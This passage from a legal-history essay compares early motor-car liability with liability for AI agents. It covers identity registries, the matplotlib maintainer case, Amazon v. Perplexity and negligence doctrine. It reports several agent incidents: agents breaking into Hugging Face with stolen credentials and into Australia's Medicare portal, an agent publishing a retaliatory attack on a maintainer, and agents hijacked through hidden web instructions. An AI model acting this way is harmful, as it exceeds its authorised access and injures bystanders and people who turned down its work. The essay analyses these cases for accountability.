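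That was a serious obstacle in the United States, where drivers often crossed state lines. Under *Pennoyer v. Neff*, an 1878 Supreme Court decision, a state's courts could generally order a person to pay only if an official had handed him the legal papers inside that state or he had consented to the court's authority. A pedestrian injured in Massachusetts by a Pennsylvania driver might therefore have to sue in Pennsylvania, even if she knew who had hit her.

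New Jersey required visiting motorists, before driving there, to sign a form appointing a state official to receive legal papers for them. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1916. A 1923 Massachusetts law required no form and treated driving on the state's roads as equivalent to signing one. Someone injured by a visiting driver could deliver the papers by leaving them with the state registrar, along with two dollars, and sending the driver a copy by registered mail.

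Hess, a Pennsylvanian, drove into Pawloski on a public road in Worcester, Massachusetts, and argued that the state's courts had no power over him. In *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Massachusetts law, noting that "motor vehicles are dangerous machines" even when people drive them carefully. It reasoned that if the state could keep a visitor out until he signed a form, it could also treat his driving as the signature. But a year later the Court struck down a New Jersey law because it did not require anyone to tell the driver that he was being sued.

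The American constitution already required Pennsylvania to honour Massachusetts judgments, so the decision did not make them easier to collect. No such rule exists between countries. If Services Australia won damages from OpenAI in an Australian court, it would have to ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment before it could seize anything there.

### Following an agent to its operator

The closest modern equivalent of the number plate came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators. In the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, an operator registers each agent with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a responsible person or company and issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. A pseudonymous identifier does not reveal whom it belongs to. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each site sees a different identifier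 for the same user, so two sites cannot match their records by comparing identifiers.

Suppose that a marketing company's agent deletes appointments from a small clinic's booking system. When the agent first connected, the booking system asked for an identifier, confirmed with the registry that it was genuine and logged it. The clinic notices the damage a day later, finds the identifier and asks the registry who is behind it. The registry can refuse. A neutral third party holds the company's details in escrow and discloses them only through a legal process, and only if the agent has caused harm. The clinic's lawyer gets a court order, and the clinic learns the company's name and can sue.

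The company has less room to evade responsibility than a car owner had in 1905, because it cannot say that a friend had borrowed the agent. It might still say that somebody hijacked the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page, and the clinic would then need the company's records to check this.

The registry could also hold a profile of each agent, listing the models it runs on, the tests those models have undergone, and what its principal has authorised it to do. Each site would decide how much of this to ask for. A newspaper might ignore identity, while a bank might want to see the authorisation. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials to be made.

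This design suits a business that is deciding whether to deal with an agent, but it suits bystanders less well. A car shows its number to everybody, including people who have no dealings with it, whereas an agent would show its identifier only to a site that asked. An agent that breaks in avoids that check. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials, and an agent doing that is unlikely to present its own identifier.

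Hadfield and colleagues say that industry could begin without new legislation or a new government body, using standards that largely exist. But in her own paper, Hadfield says that private schemes can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction, and that relations with third parties, which include bystanders, need public registration. As with models, she would require businesses to check an agent's registration, so that revoking it would shut a dangerous agent out of the economy. A voluntary scheme might therefore be a reasonable start for shops and banks, but the clinic needs a compulsory one.

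### Registers, corporations and signatures

Other proposals differ mostly in what the identifier leads to. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) borrows from company law to propose three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier makes it an object with a defined legal status and offers protections, including limited liability, to attract volunteers. The top tier also requires the operator to post a bond. Limited liability is an odd incentive from the bystander's point of view, because it would encourage operators to identify themselves by capping what an injured person could collect from them, although Werbach would let courts set the cap aside in some cases.

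Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to a human principal, as a number plate connects a car to its owner. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as an actor that has stable goals and that the law could punish or reward. They think both are necessary, because even a careful operator often can't predict or monitor what an agent does. Similarly, the law punishes employees for their crimes because employers can't prevent them all.

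Their solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Every official act of the company would need a digital certificate, and the law would require identifiable human owners, which would establish thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to come from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both, so the agents in charge would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. The agents that remained in charge would take care not to cause harm, because damages would hurt their goals.

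That last part is speculative, since nobody has tested such a company. The certificate requirement also leaves a gap for bystanders, because an act without the certificate does not count as an act of the A-corp. This works well for contracts, since a supplier will refuse to deal with an agent that lacks a certificate. But an agent can break into a server without one, and then the victim has to find its operator by other means.

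Estonia plans to assign each AI agent a "personal identification code" that would link it to the person or company behind it. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, also wants agents to carry limited authorisations, such as permission to view data or spend up to a fixed sum. According to Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’*, he gave no start date and did not say how the government would enforce the scheme or whether it would cover foreign agents that handle Estonian data.

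Engineers have meanwhile worked on signatures, which are harder to forge than a metal plate. An operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A program without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and a copied one soon expires. Cloudflare and others began turning this into a standard in 2025 under the name Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

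A signature proves that a request came from whoever holds the key, but the site still has to find out who that is. DNSid, a design from a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital, ties each agent to a domain name. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, has joined the project's advisory council (*A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, The Next Web). Most registrars hide the names of private domain owners, so a victim would often need a court order to identify the owner here too.

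*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a personal draft that the internet's standards body has not adopted, addresses how easy it is to make new identities. At the two highest levels of assurance, an agent must be linked to a physical security chip or token, and each chip or token can support only one identity. Agents without such hardware can still register at a lower level, clearly labelled. But the system allows agents with no human operator, and nobody in it may revoke an identity. Hadfield's off-switch would therefore be impossible, although each site could still refuse the agent. Someone seeking compensation could trace a harmful act to a permanent, unforgeable identity and find that the agent has no human operator.

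| Scheme | Where the identifier leads | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | The principal, through a legal process | Nobody at first |
| Werbach | A registered agent, with a bond at the top tier | Nobody, but registration brings legal protections |
| Arbel and colleagues | The human owners of an A-corp | Companies run by agents, eventually by law |
| Estonia | The person or company behind the agent | Not yet clear |
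| DNSid | The holder of a domain name | Nobody |
| Drake | The agent, with or without a human operator | Nobody |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone authorised it, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. Number plates had the same limit, and they became useful to victims only because statutes required owners to register truthfully and to name the driver.

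### The matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small code improvement to matplotlib, a free program that many scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected the code because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and nobody knew whose agent it was.

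In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how he collected the agent's public activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in. He concluded that he was probably dealing with a machine acting alone, but he could not tell who had set it going. He asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs, and called for agent IDs and for rules making operators liable.

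The operator came forward anonymously within days and called the project a social experiment. The operator said that they had given the agent little guidance, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post beforehand, but nobody can verify this. The operator responded to the criticism by telling the agent that it "should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Because the operator had switched between models from several companies, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The Shamblog estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions and a 20% chance that the operator directed it.

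Shambaugh never learned the operator's name, although he found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them. An American court might have helped, because people can sue an anonymous author as a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the website to hand over its records on the author. GitHub, the site where the agent offered its code, would have had an email address and connection records. But this takes money and time, and the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, so the records might not have identified the operator.

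If GitHub had required agent IDs, it would have held an identifier for the account, and Shambaugh would have needed one court order to find the operator instead of a series of them. But the operator could have avoided this by moving the agent to a site that didn't require an ID. Shambaugh had advantages that most victims lack. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to publish his side the same day.

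### Amazon and the agent that gave no name

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow such products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A user-agent string is the text a browser or bot sends to identify itself to a website, and any program can easily send a false one.

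Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, but stays prevented the order from taking effect, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order.

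The judges' reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant was "a tool, not a person". It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

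McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since it treats them as the ones who act. Someone whose system an assistant damaged might get only the name of a shopper who had no idea what the software was doing.

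Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then went back to court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the ruling depended on Comet's technical design, a factual mistake could matter a great deal. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

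The ruling neither requires an agent to identify itself nor allows it to hide. Perplexity has argued that an assistant should have the same access as the shopper it works for, and Amazon sells its own shopping assistant. Motorists who feared harassment in 1903 had a similar complaint. When an agent identifies itself, injured people can find its owner more easily, but competitors can also block it more easily. Identifiers that showed only that someone was responsible for an agent would make blocking by competitors less of a problem, although Amazon could still refuse every agent.

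### Copies, unregistered agents and privacy

A number plate identifies a single car, but an agent can copy itself, split into versions or merge with other agents, and may exist for only a fraction of a second. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's service and recruits a cluster of small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI calls because some of these agents got into a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the agent that approved the plan.

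An injured stranger mainly needs to find an agent's operator, so it matters less which copy caused the harm. A taxi company with 700 cabs has 700 plates, and all of them can be traced to the company. If every copy of an agent carried its operator's identifier, the clinic would not need to know which copy deleted the appointments. Hadfield and colleagues also want the protocol to record an agent's ancestry, so that a merged agent could be traced to everyone who contributed to it. If several operators' agents caused the harm together, a court would still have to divide the blame, and to do that it would need someone to have kept logs.

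Agents that don't identify themselves are a harder problem. A car without a plate stood out on the road in 1905, and a constable could stop it. An agent's unsigned request to a website looks like a visit from a person, as Comet's did, and no officer is there to stop it. A site could demand proof of identity from every visitor, but then people would have to prove that they were not agents, as CAPTCHAs already require. A milder approach would give signed agents better access and slow down or refuse unsigned traffic that looks automated. This gives honest operators a reason to sign but does nothing to stop malicious ones.

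Open-weight models make evasion easier still because, as Shambaugh pointed out, an operator can run one on a home computer without any company knowing. The usual reply is to check identity where an agent needs something it cannot easily get alone. Arbel and colleagues suggest access to American markets and computing power, and Hadfield and colleagues mention bank accounts and rented chips. Large attacks need a lot of computing, so a check at the cloud provider would catch some of them. It would not have caught MJ Rathbun, which needed little more than a virtual machine and subscriptions to a few models. For home-built cars, the law puts the duty to register on whoever uses the car on the road. Running an unregistered agent could likewise be an offence even if no harm followed, though the police would usually learn of it only afterwards.

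Privacy is the objection to agent IDs with the best historical support. In 1989 a stalker murdered the American actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994. In Britain anyone with "reasonable cause" can ask for a registered keeper's details, and private parking companies now do so millions of times a year. A register of agents could expose much more, because an agent's activity includes its owner's purchases, medical questions and political reading.

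Separate identifiers for each site, escrow and court orders address much of this. A rule that allows disclosure only after harm is stricter than the British rule for cars. But the escrow holder would be an attractive target for hackers and for governments that wanted to know who had asked what. Requiring legal process also protects people only as well as the local courts do, and a clinic that had to wait a year for a court order might well prefer the British rule.

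### A duty to stop for operators

An identifier does not help a victim who does not know about the harm. Services Australia, for example, did not know until OpenAI told it. Motoring law dealt with this by putting a duty to stop on the driver, who was there and knew what had happened. The equivalent for agents is a duty on the operator to stop the agent, preserve its records and tell the injured party, within a fixed time.

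California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but to a state office rather than the victim. It defines these incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a breach like the Medicare one. OpenAI waited about four weeks to report that breach, whereas British drivers in 1930 had 24 hours to report an accident.

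Drivers objected that stopping meant incriminating themselves. An American company cannot raise that objection, because the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. But companies have the same financial incentive to conceal a breach as drivers had to flee. If victims rarely discover a breach, a company that stays quiet will rarely pay, and only a heavy penalty for concealment would make reporting cheaper.

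The other difficulty is that an operator may not know about the harm. In *Harding v Price* (1948), an English court held that a driver who had not noticed a collision could not be guilty of failing to report it. The driver had been pulling a noisy trailer. An operator running thousands of agents without monitoring would be unaware of collisions of its own every day, and would have a reason not to start monitoring. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only in a retrospective review. A duty to report would therefore also need a duty to check for harm, and to keep records long enough for someone to search them.

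## Fault: what an injured bystander had to prove

Rosa Lewis knew who had killed her nine-year-old son, Branch. He had been watching other children skate when he started across an Atlanta street and Percy Pybus ran him down in a borrowed car. A criminal court convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter. Mrs Lewis sued the car's owner and the garage, presumably because they could pay and Pybus could not. She lost before any jury heard the case, for reasons Judge Powell gave in *Lewis v. Amorous* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 1907).

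The defendants had demurred, meaning they argued that the law gave Mrs Lewis no claim even if everything she alleged was true. The court therefore assumed that Pybus had driven recklessly into a group of children without sounding his horn, and asked only whether the defendants were liable for his driving.

Mrs Lewis first argued that Pybus had the car with permission and so was driving as the defendants' agent. Powell replied that an employer answers for an employee only while the employee is doing the employer's business, and that nobody becomes an agent just by borrowing a car. He cited a New York ruling that an owner need not pay when his chauffeur disobeyed orders and took the car out for his own pleasure. Powell also thought her claim would have survived this stage if she had simply alleged that the defendants killed the boy through their agent, but her explanation of how Pybus became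 their agent showed that he was not one.

Powell also rejected her argument that the law should treat a car like a ferocious animal, answering that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them". He thought it went against common sense to call it careless to leave the garage unlocked, even though an inexperienced youth could take the car. Even if it was careless, Pybus was old enough to be responsible for his own actions, and the law treated his recklessness as the cause of the death.

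Jain points out that, under the ordinary law of negligence, the court could instead have asked whether a careful owner would let an unlicensed youth take out such a machine. Some legislatures later went further and made owners liable for harm caused by people who borrowed their cars. Powell remarked that Georgia had not yet passed the motoring rules that many other states had. Georgia passed an act in 1910.

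### Four steps, and where claims failed

Powell wrote that Pybus would have been liable if Mrs Lewis had sued him. A bystander who sued a driver had to show that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he had been careless, and that his carelessness had caused her injury. She also had to avoid a finding of contributory negligence, meaning carelessness of her own.

Drivers plainly owed care to people they might hit, so the duty was rarely in dispute. But the law did not compensate every loss. When someone died, the relatives could generally recover only the money they had lost by the death, so Mrs Lewis had to claim that she depended on a nine-year-old. In *Clark v London General Omnibus Co* (1906), the English Court of Appeal refused a father even the cost of his daughter's funeral.

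Proving carelessness was harder. In a 1934 House of Lords debate, *Road Traffic Compensation for Accidents*, a peer quoted Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, as saying that the injured man "is the very last man who can prove it". Another peer cited a Ministry of Transport analysis of fatal accidents. In nearly 68% of them, the pedestrian or cyclist was dead or dying and could not give an account, while the driver usually could. Jain adds that the police had little training in reporting accidents and that accident reconstruction did not become a profession until much later, so victims depended on whichever witnesses came forward.

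Courts sometimes accepted the accident itself as evidence of bad driving. They did so in *Ellor v Selfridge* (1930), where a shop's van mounted the pavement and hit people there, because vans do not normally do that. But a collision in the roadway was not enough by itself to show bad driving. If the driver had been careful, the victim got no compensation, however badly hurt. Bartrip (2010) notes in *No-Fault Compensation on the Roads in Twentieth Century Britain* that this was still so in 1975, when the House of Lords rejected Clifford Snelling's claim. A car had hit Snelling when he was seven and cycling, and he had brain damage, but nobody could show that the motorist was to blame.

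Even a driver who had clearly broken the law could argue that the offence had not caused the injury. Sankey gave peers a rule of thumb that a car covers half as many yards each second as its speed in miles an hour. Suppose a child steps out nine yards in front of a car doing 30 in a 20 zone. The car covers 15 yards in the second or so that the driver needs to react. At 20 miles an hour it would have covered 10 yards and still hit the child. The driver can therefore argue that speeding did not cause the collision, and the parents have to prove that a slower car would have done the child less harm.

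Contributory negligence was the harshest step because it was all or nothing. If a jury valued a pedestrian's injury at £1,000 and thought her a tenth to blame, she received nothing under the strict rule, rather than £900. Courts softened this a little by letting her recover if the driver had the last clear chance to avoid her. Marquette Law School (2022) traces the first full American statement of contributory negligence to a New York case of 1839, presumably *Hartfield v. Roper*, in which a sleigh ran over a two-year-old sitting in the road. The court refused damages because his parents should not have let him get there.

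Ninety years later, according to Hansard, Lord Buckmaster described to the Lords a mother carrying the body of her six-year-old, and remarked bitterly that "the child may have been guilty of negligence". Commercial Motor reported that the Earl of Kinnoul replied that Buckmaster had overlooked how many accidents pedestrians caused. Both men could have been right, since many pedestrians were careless, but this rule excused a driver's large mistake if the victim had made a small one. Britain did not abandon the rule until 1945, and most American states kept it until the 1970s or later.

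Suing was also expensive. Lord Danesfort, who wanted drivers to pay without proof of fault, told the House of Lords (1932) about *M'Lean v. Bell*. In February 1929 a car knocked down a girl in Scotland and injured her gravely. The driver's insurer argued, among other things, that she had been careless. After four trials, two of them before juries, she won £750 in May 1932. "The lawyers had most of it," another peer called out. Danesfort thought that many injured pedestrians, who were seldom insured, accepted whatever the insurer offered because they could not afford a case like hers.

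Sankey gave some evidence to the contrary. He thought judges with experience of these cases would say that the plaintiff won most of them. That may well be true of the cases judges saw, but those cases leave out people who had no witness, never found the driver or settled for small sums. Nobody seems to have counted those people.

### When the driver had broken a safety rule

Safety regulations might have spared victims from having to prove carelessness. In *Phillips v. Britannia Hygienic Laundry* (1923), an axle broke on the laundry's lorry, and a wheel came off and damaged Phillips's vehicle. The axle's dangerous defect violated the regulations, but the laundry had not been careless, because it had recently sent the lorry to competent mechanics for an overhaul.

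Phillips argued that breaking the regulations was enough to make the laundry pay. The English Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the laundry owed its duty to follow them to the public at large, that the state enforced this duty by punishing offenders, and that Parliament could not have meant to make owners pay for every hidden defect. The state could therefore fine the laundry and keep the money, while Phillips paid for his own repairs. He had also argued at first that lorry owners should pay regardless of fault, as owners of traction engines did, but he dropped this point on appeal, according to *Motor-cars and the Rule in Rylands v. Fletcher*.

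American courts were more willing to use motoring statutes in civil claims. In *Williams v. Raper* (1913), decided by the Supreme Court of Georgia, the plaintiff said that a car had come round a sharp bend at 40 miles an hour, frightened his horse and overturned his buggy. Georgia's act of 1910 set a limit of six miles an hour on such bends, so he could allege that the driver had exceeded it and did not have to argue about what speed was reasonable.

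The same approach could defeat a victim's claim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy at night and killed the man driving it. The buggy lacked the lights that the law required, and New York's highest court held that this was negligence in itself. The man's widow lost her jury verdict. Whether a safety rule helped bystanders therefore depended partly on whether it also put duties on them.

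### Horses, not steam engines

At first, judges had no law specific to cars, so they looked for the closest existing law. Many of the first lawsuits concerned frightened horses. In *Murphy v. Wait*, a 1905 New York appeal, a horse shied at a car and overturned a wagon, throwing out a passenger. New York law required motorists to stop when someone with a restive horse raised a hand. The passenger argued that the driver should have stopped regardless of any signal once he saw that the horse was afraid. The defense suggested that she had been careless because she had screamed. The judges sent the case to a jury and remarked that such accidents had become common and lawsuits over them frequent.

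These cases produced two lasting principles: using a car on the road was not careless in itself, and the driver had to take care. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), an Indiana court said, "The law does not denounce motor carriages, as such," and gave cars an equal right to the road as long as they were reasonably safe. In *McDonald v. Yoder*, a Kansas court required the driver to take every reasonable precaution against frightening horses, in proportion to the apparent danger.

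Both principles suited the facts of these cases. The two sides were usually adults with their own vehicles, the car often hit nobody, and both drivers usually survived to testify. A motorist who saw a nervous horse had time to stop. Horses also got used to cars, so the problem looked temporary. Courts then applied the same principles to pedestrians run down in cities, where the car's weight and speed did the damage and there was seldom time for anyone to raise a hand to signal.

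The influence of these early cases is easy to exaggerate. English courts had been deciding claims against careless coachmen since the eighteenth century, and by the mid-nineteenth century they treated those claims as negligence. A judge who had never seen a frightened-horse case would probably have reached the same rule for pedestrians. The early cases may have mattered more for the questions they left out, such as whether a manufacturer should have built a less dangerous car.

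Jain notes that courts compared cars with bicycles and carriages rather than with steamships, which Congress had regulated because they were dangerous. Under a federal law of 1838, a burst steamboat boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. A similar rule for cars would have put the burden of explanation on the driver. But a car looked like a carriage and ran on the same roads, and judges seem to have relied on that likeness more than on the danger.

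Courts can reuse such comparisons decades later. In 1900 a New York court considered whether a carefully driven motor carriage was a nuisance because it scared a horse. It thought that a machine that went "puffing and snorting through the streets" might be a nuisance, but that this one was not. In 1952 the California Supreme Court quoted that passage in *Anderson v. Souza*, a dispute over an airfield.

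### Why fault won

The historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that nineteenth-century American judges replaced strict liability with negligence to subsidise growing industries, which then had to compensate fewer of the people they injured. On this view, motorists later benefited from a rule that had protected railways.

There are good reasons to doubt that English judges meant to favour industry. They disagreed widely with one another, many came from landed families that disliked industry, and many of the principles they applied were older than the factories. The earlier law was not a general rule of strict liability either. Most people hurt by accident before the nineteenth century had no claim against anybody, so the negligence rule often left victims better off. Gary Schwartz, who studied nineteenth-century American decisions, also rejected the idea that courts favoured major industries.

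Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, accepts that strict liability came first in America but attributes the move to negligence more to technology than to class. He proposes that the choice of rule depends on four things: how often a technology injures people, how badly, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful people think the technology is. Railways caused so many serious injuries, and seemed so valuable, that courts would not make them pay for everything. The model fits cars less well. By the 1920s cars were killing far more people than before and claims were hard to prove, which might have favoured a rule that did not require proof of fault, but courts kept to negligence.

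Jain puts more weight on how judges saw the car. Once they had classed it as an ordinary object, harmless unless somebody drove it badly, they had to blame every death on a driver, a pedestrian or a mother. They no longer considered the danger of the car itself, and bystanders had no claim over its design. Jain thinks Powell's joke about stalled cars shows the outlook of a would-be owner and even a frustrated driver. That may read too much into a joke, but Powell did discuss what it was like to ride in a car without discussing what it was like to be hit by one.

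In *Motor-cars and the Rule in Rylands v. Fletcher*, J. R. Spencer finds some of the English judges in the Royal Automobile Club's 1911 list of members, although one of them, Lord Alverstone, had favoured strict liability for motor buses. There is more evidence of the motoring organisations' views. According to a passage Spencer quotes, they argued at the end of the 1920s that the law already controlled cars so tightly that any injury to an outsider must be the outsider's own fault.

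The courts probably kept the negligence rule mostly out of habit, since road collisions were already negligence cases and judges could leave them there without deciding anything new. Habit does not explain why legislatures also kept it, because they had already dropped the fault requirement for injuries at work. Parliament made employers pay for those injuries regardless of fault in 1897, after years of pressure from trade unions, and American states followed from about 1910. *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930* (White, 2014) describes how other accidents stayed within the law of negligence. Workers had unions and could use their votes together, while people who would one day be hit by a car had no reason to organise beforehand, and motorists already had clubs.

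### What counts as care with an AI agent

In the previous section's example, a marketing company's agent deleted a clinic's appointments, and the clinic traced the agent to the company through an agent ID. The clinic would still have to prove negligence, and would first have to say what a careful operator would have done.

American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. It is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose the marketing company would pay $60 a month to have an employee approve every deletion, and a mistaken deletion would cost a stranger $40,000. If the agent would make that mistake once in 400 months on average, the expected harm is $100 a month, and the company should have paid for the check. If it would do so once in 1,000 months, the expected harm is $40 a month, and skipping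 the check was reasonable.

The result depends on a number that nobody knows for a model released a few weeks earlier. The developer, which has tested the model, can make the best guess, while the marketing company may have only an advertisement to go on. Operators will also say that they did what everyone else does. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios then, but he held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap, available device. A court could say the same of logs and alarms for agents.

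An operator that has already seen its agents misbehave, as OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face, is in a weaker position because it cannot claim it had no warning.

### Who holds the evidence

The clinic could tell from its own records which appointments disappeared and when, but not what the company had told the agent to do, which permissions it had given the agent or whether earlier warnings had gone unread. The company or its AI supplier has those records. Many injured pedestrians were in a better position, because they at least had a chance of finding a witness.

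In American courts, a claimant can demand documents from the other side, but normally only after her claim has survived an early motion to dismiss. Since 2007, federal courts have required a claim to contain enough facts to be plausible at that stage. The clinic might lose there because it knows too little, whereas Mrs Lewis lost at the equivalent stage because she had said too much. To address this kind of problem, the European Commission proposed in 2022 that courts be able to order companies to disclose evidence about risky AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

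The reasoning in *Ellor v Selfridge* could help without a new statute. An agent inside a computer system it had no permission to enter is rather like a van on the pavement, since either seldom happens when people take proper care. A court could treat the intrusion as evidence of carelessness and leave it to the operator to produce logs supporting a better explanation. The comparison would not help much where an agent had permission to use a system and then damaged it, as in the clinic's case.

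### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Negligence covers only harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and much depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. Few people would have predicted that an agent researching medical spending would break into Australia's Medicare portal. It is much easier to predict that an agent without the usual safeguards might get into a system it had no right to enter, and easier still after 2026.

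*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews scholars' views on this. Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the particular harm was not. Maarten Herbosch also thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and that negligence law needs adjusting rather than replacing. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how courts will decide, so two judges might disagree about the same accident.

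Abungu is most concerned with the first step, duty, because judges in some American states use foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed any duty. If a claim fails there, the court may never consider the evidence. Abungu would have courts accept in general that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the detailed argument for the later steps. Abungu reasons that developers made their systems hard to predict by putting performance ahead of making them understandable, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability.

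That argument is strong against a developer that could have built something more transparent for a little more money. It is weaker to the extent that nobody knows how to build an equally capable system that people can fully understand, although the developer still chose to release what it had. It hardly applies to the marketing company, which made no such design choices. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it leaves out most of the harm that agents have done to bystanders so far.

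One part of the Lewis decision would help people harmed by AI agents. Powell did not hold the owner or the garage liable because a responsible person, Pybus, had acted between their conduct and the boy's death. An AI agent is not a responsible person in law, so its operator could not blame it as the owner and the garage could blame Pybus. Powell contrasted Pybus with a child too young to know better, and said a railway might have to pay if it left a handcar where children would play with it and they hurt a passenger. An agent is more like those children than like Pybus. If a stranger had hijacked the agent, however, the operator could blame the stranger in the same way.

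No court appears to have decided a bystander's negligence claim against the operator of an AI agent. The leading American ruling on harm from AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerned a teenager who killed himself after months of using a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let his mother's claims go ahead and was willing to treat the chatbot as a product. But the teenager had chosen to use the chatbot, whereas a bystander has usually never heard of the agent. If courts build the law of agents on such cases, the early rules may suit bystanders as badly as the frightened-horse rules suited pedestrians.

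Courts also face a new choice of what to compare the technology with. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that courts should compare self-driving cars with horses, because both perceive the world around them. A tool's user is responsible for his own carelessness, but an animal's keeper must also consider what it may do by itself. Someone running an AI agent is in a position closer to the keeper's.

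### Lost money and lost data

Most early motoring claims involved broken bones, dead horses or smashed carts, which courts clearly recognized as harm. Bystanders harmed by AI agents mostly lose money, time or data. In many countries, a person who carelessly causes financial loss without injury or physical damage usually does not have to pay for it. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise make a defendant liable to thousands of people.

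California, where many AI developers are based, applied this rule in 2019 in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. A huge leak from an underground gas storage site had driven thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local shops lost customers. The state's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the shops from purely financial loss. A clinic that had to pay staff to phone every patient could face the same objection.

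Deleted data is a harder case. The clinic's computers still work, so a court might find no physical damage, even though the clinic has lost data it owned and needed. Some courts make exceptions for information. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue their employer for carelessly storing personal data that thieves then took. That claim was against the organisation that held the data, so patients whose records an agent stole might find it easier to sue the clinic than the company whose agent broke in.

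In America, victims of a computer break-in can also sue under the federal law against hacking for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. But that law requires intentional access, and a company will say it never intended its agent to enter the victim's system. If a court agreed, the victim would have to sue for negligence, where the rule about financial loss applies.

The defendant would then point to the victim's own conduct, such as a reused password, a missing backup or software that nobody had updated. In most places, a victim's carelessness now only reduces the damages. The old rule, under which a careless victim can recover nothing, still applies in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world.

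## Strict liability: payment without proof of fault

By the 1930s, much of Europe had moved away from the fault rule, which English and American judges treated as the natural way to deal with road accidents. Germany and Austria passed statutes that made people who ran cars pay for the harm they caused even when nobody could prove carelessness. French judges reached a similar result by reinterpreting an old code. England came close to dropping the fault rule twice, in the courts before the First World War and in Parliament in the 1930s, but kept it.

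### Germany's law of 1909

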